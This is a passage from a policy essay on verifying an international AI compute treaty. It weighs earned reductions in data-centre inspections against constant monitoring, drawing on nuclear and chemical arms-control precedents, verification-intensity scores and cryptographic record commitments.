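The best defence against a government that waits to cheat is to keep a good chance of detecting violations after monitoring is relaxed. Suppose half the would-be cheaters waited, and they all start once monitoring becomes lighter. If inspectors can still catch 30% of them each year, three more clean years lower the 5.9% to 2.1%. If inspectors can catch only 5% each year, those years lower it to 5.1%. The inspectorate could also bring back full monitoring for randomly chosen months, so that a government could never be sure it was safe to cheat. Neither measure helps much if a country needs only one violation and can finish it before anyone responds.

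### Pressure, bias, stale evidence and lost staff

A good rating would be valuable, especially if a country needed one to buy chips, as Belfield's plan might imply. Governments and chip companies would press the inspectorate to grant it and resist losing it. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council appoints and can recall the head of the technical body, and each council member can veto the body's decisions. The United States or China could therefore veto a downgrade of its own rating.

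If relief ended each year unless the inspectors renewed it, that veto would be weaker, because blocking a decision would restore full monitoring. The inspectors would still face pressure, since the council also sets the budget and could replace a director who refused to renew. They might avoid that conflict by approving doubtful cases.

Accusations of bias would be as likely as they were in the nuclear dispute over state-level approaches. Scher and colleagues accept that treating data centres differently could make their treaty less viable if governments saw the differences as unfair. A country that feels badly treated may also look for other partners. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, argued that the export tiers gave countries outside the top group a reason to turn to open-source AI, with China as its backer.

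A published formula would address many of these complaints. It could set the number of visits to a site based on its chips, its network and its record of data failures, and an independent auditor could examine every exception. But the auditor would have few cases to compare, because most leading AI development is in the United States and China, whereas the IAEA applies integrated safeguards in dozens of countries. If the two countries were treated differently, the auditor could not point to a similar pair to show that the difference was normal.

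Evidence of good behaviour would also go out of date faster than it does in nuclear safeguards. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A finding that a country has no hidden cluster of 10,000 chips loses much of its value if 2,000 newer chips can do the same work. Better methods for spreading training over many small sites would also weaken such a finding, and Harack and colleagues assume that this kind of training will become practical with little loss of efficiency. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run for inspectors to detect.

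The inspectorate could record which chips and methods it considered for each finding, and let the finding lapse when those chips or methods changed. Applied strictly, this rule would make lighter monitoring impossible to earn, because a country that needed three clean years would have to start again at least once. As a compromise, the country could keep its credit for giving inspectors access and answering their questions, but inspectors would repeat the technical search whenever a new chip or method made the previous search unreliable. Somebody would still have to decide which changes were big enough to require a new search, and countries with good ratings would argue that few were.

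Staffing is a more ordinary problem. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people. If inspectors' seven-year terms ended evenly over time, about 43% of those who knew a site under full monitoring would have left after three years of lighter checks.

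A permanent reserve, with regular exercises at real data centres, would preserve some of that knowledge. Fifty engineers paid at the bottom of the industry range would cost $25 million a year. That is much less than a large data centre costs, but governments would be paying for people they hoped not to need. Recruits who planned to return to industry would also have a reason not to offend future employers.

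### Rivals judging each other

The IAEA has granted earned reductions only to states that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it judged those states as an outside agency. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States and China would judge each other.

Arms control between the nuclear powers is a closer precedent for data centre monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how these states told each other the number, type and location of the weapons that a treaty covered, then checked the declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. The INF Treaty reduced inspections on a fixed schedule, so neither side had to assess the other to decide when to reduce them.

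Rival governments have poor incentives to rate each other honestly. Inspections reveal useful secrets, so each government might withhold a good rating to keep its inspectors inside the other's data centres. The two might also trade good ratings because both want fewer foreign inspectors, which would leave every other country less protected. Reducing inspections only for both governments at once would prevent them from withholding good ratings, since a government that did so would get no reduction itself, but it would make trading good ratings easier.

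The two governments would also have to bargain over the number of visits. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not settle the number, because it depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. An American president who proposed cutting visits to Chinese data centres would face the same kind of argument, and opponents could cite any imaginable way of cheating as a reason to refuse.

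Rivals have nonetheless accepted intrusive inspections. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, which researches nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, brought together about 60 people to study arms control data for lessons about AI. One of the resulting papers, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for verification intensity. The score takes into account the number of verification methods, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions for national means such as satellites, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover.

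| Agreement | Main parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran and six other countries | 48.82 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Worldwide | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Worldwide | 13.82 |

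Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. This gives some hope for a treaty between the United States and China. But that explanation fits the Iran deal poorly, because inspectors went only to Iran.

The participants had two days, and Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to the number of methods and the depth of access. Their online tool lets users try other weights. The scoring may also favour treaties between two countries. Using the same database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all ten clauses protecting satellites and other national monitoring from interference were in two-party treaties. The scores describe what the agreements allowed, not how well inspections worked or whether anyone could have reduced them safely. The INF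 Treaty ranks third even though it collapsed amid accusations of cheating.

A neutral inspectorate would reduce the conflict of interest. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation for an AI treaty with many members, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. But Wan and colleagues found that agreements among many countries tend to have weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. The two leading AI powers might accept intrusive inspections from each other but refuse them from a worldwide body, or insist on controlling that body.

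### Earned relief or constant monitoring

The simplest argument for relaxing monitoring is that it would cost less, but governments may care more about protecting secrets. Daley explains that even brief, honest reports about chip use can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is and how fast it could expand in a crisis. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Relaxing monitoring would also give a government something in return for opening more of its territory to inspectors, as integrated safeguards do.

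That last reason is weaker for AI because a compute treaty can offer other rewards. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could keep using and buying advanced chips, while non-members would lose access to new ones. A country could therefore have good reason to accept inspections even if they never became lighter.

Constant monitoring has the advantage that nobody has to decide whom to trust. A cheater gains nothing by waiting for the checks to relax, and governments have no rating to dispute. Constant monitoring need not imply suspicion either. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat plants, whatever their record, cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. Short breakout times at large sites also favour constant monitoring.

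The two approaches are easier to combine if the equipment records everything but inspectors see only part of it. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this with cryptographic commitments. The operator immediately hands over a coded fingerprint of its records, so it cannot change them later without detection, but it reveals the records themselves only when inspectors ask. Both sides could then run the checks in a neutral data centre that neither could secretly control, though Harack and colleagues are not sure one can be built.

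With such a system, a country could earn fewer requests to open its records while the recording continued. Suppose a forbidden run occupies a whole site for 28 hours, and opening the records for any one of those hours would expose it. If inspectors open a random 10% of hours, they have a 95% chance of catching the run. Opening only 1% would reveal a tenth as much of the site's activity but lower the chance to about 25%. Because inspectors would find a violation in the records only after it had happened, large sites would still need automatic alarms or network limits. Opening fewer records would protect secrets without leaving gaps in the recording, and inspectors could open the skipped hours later if doubts arose.
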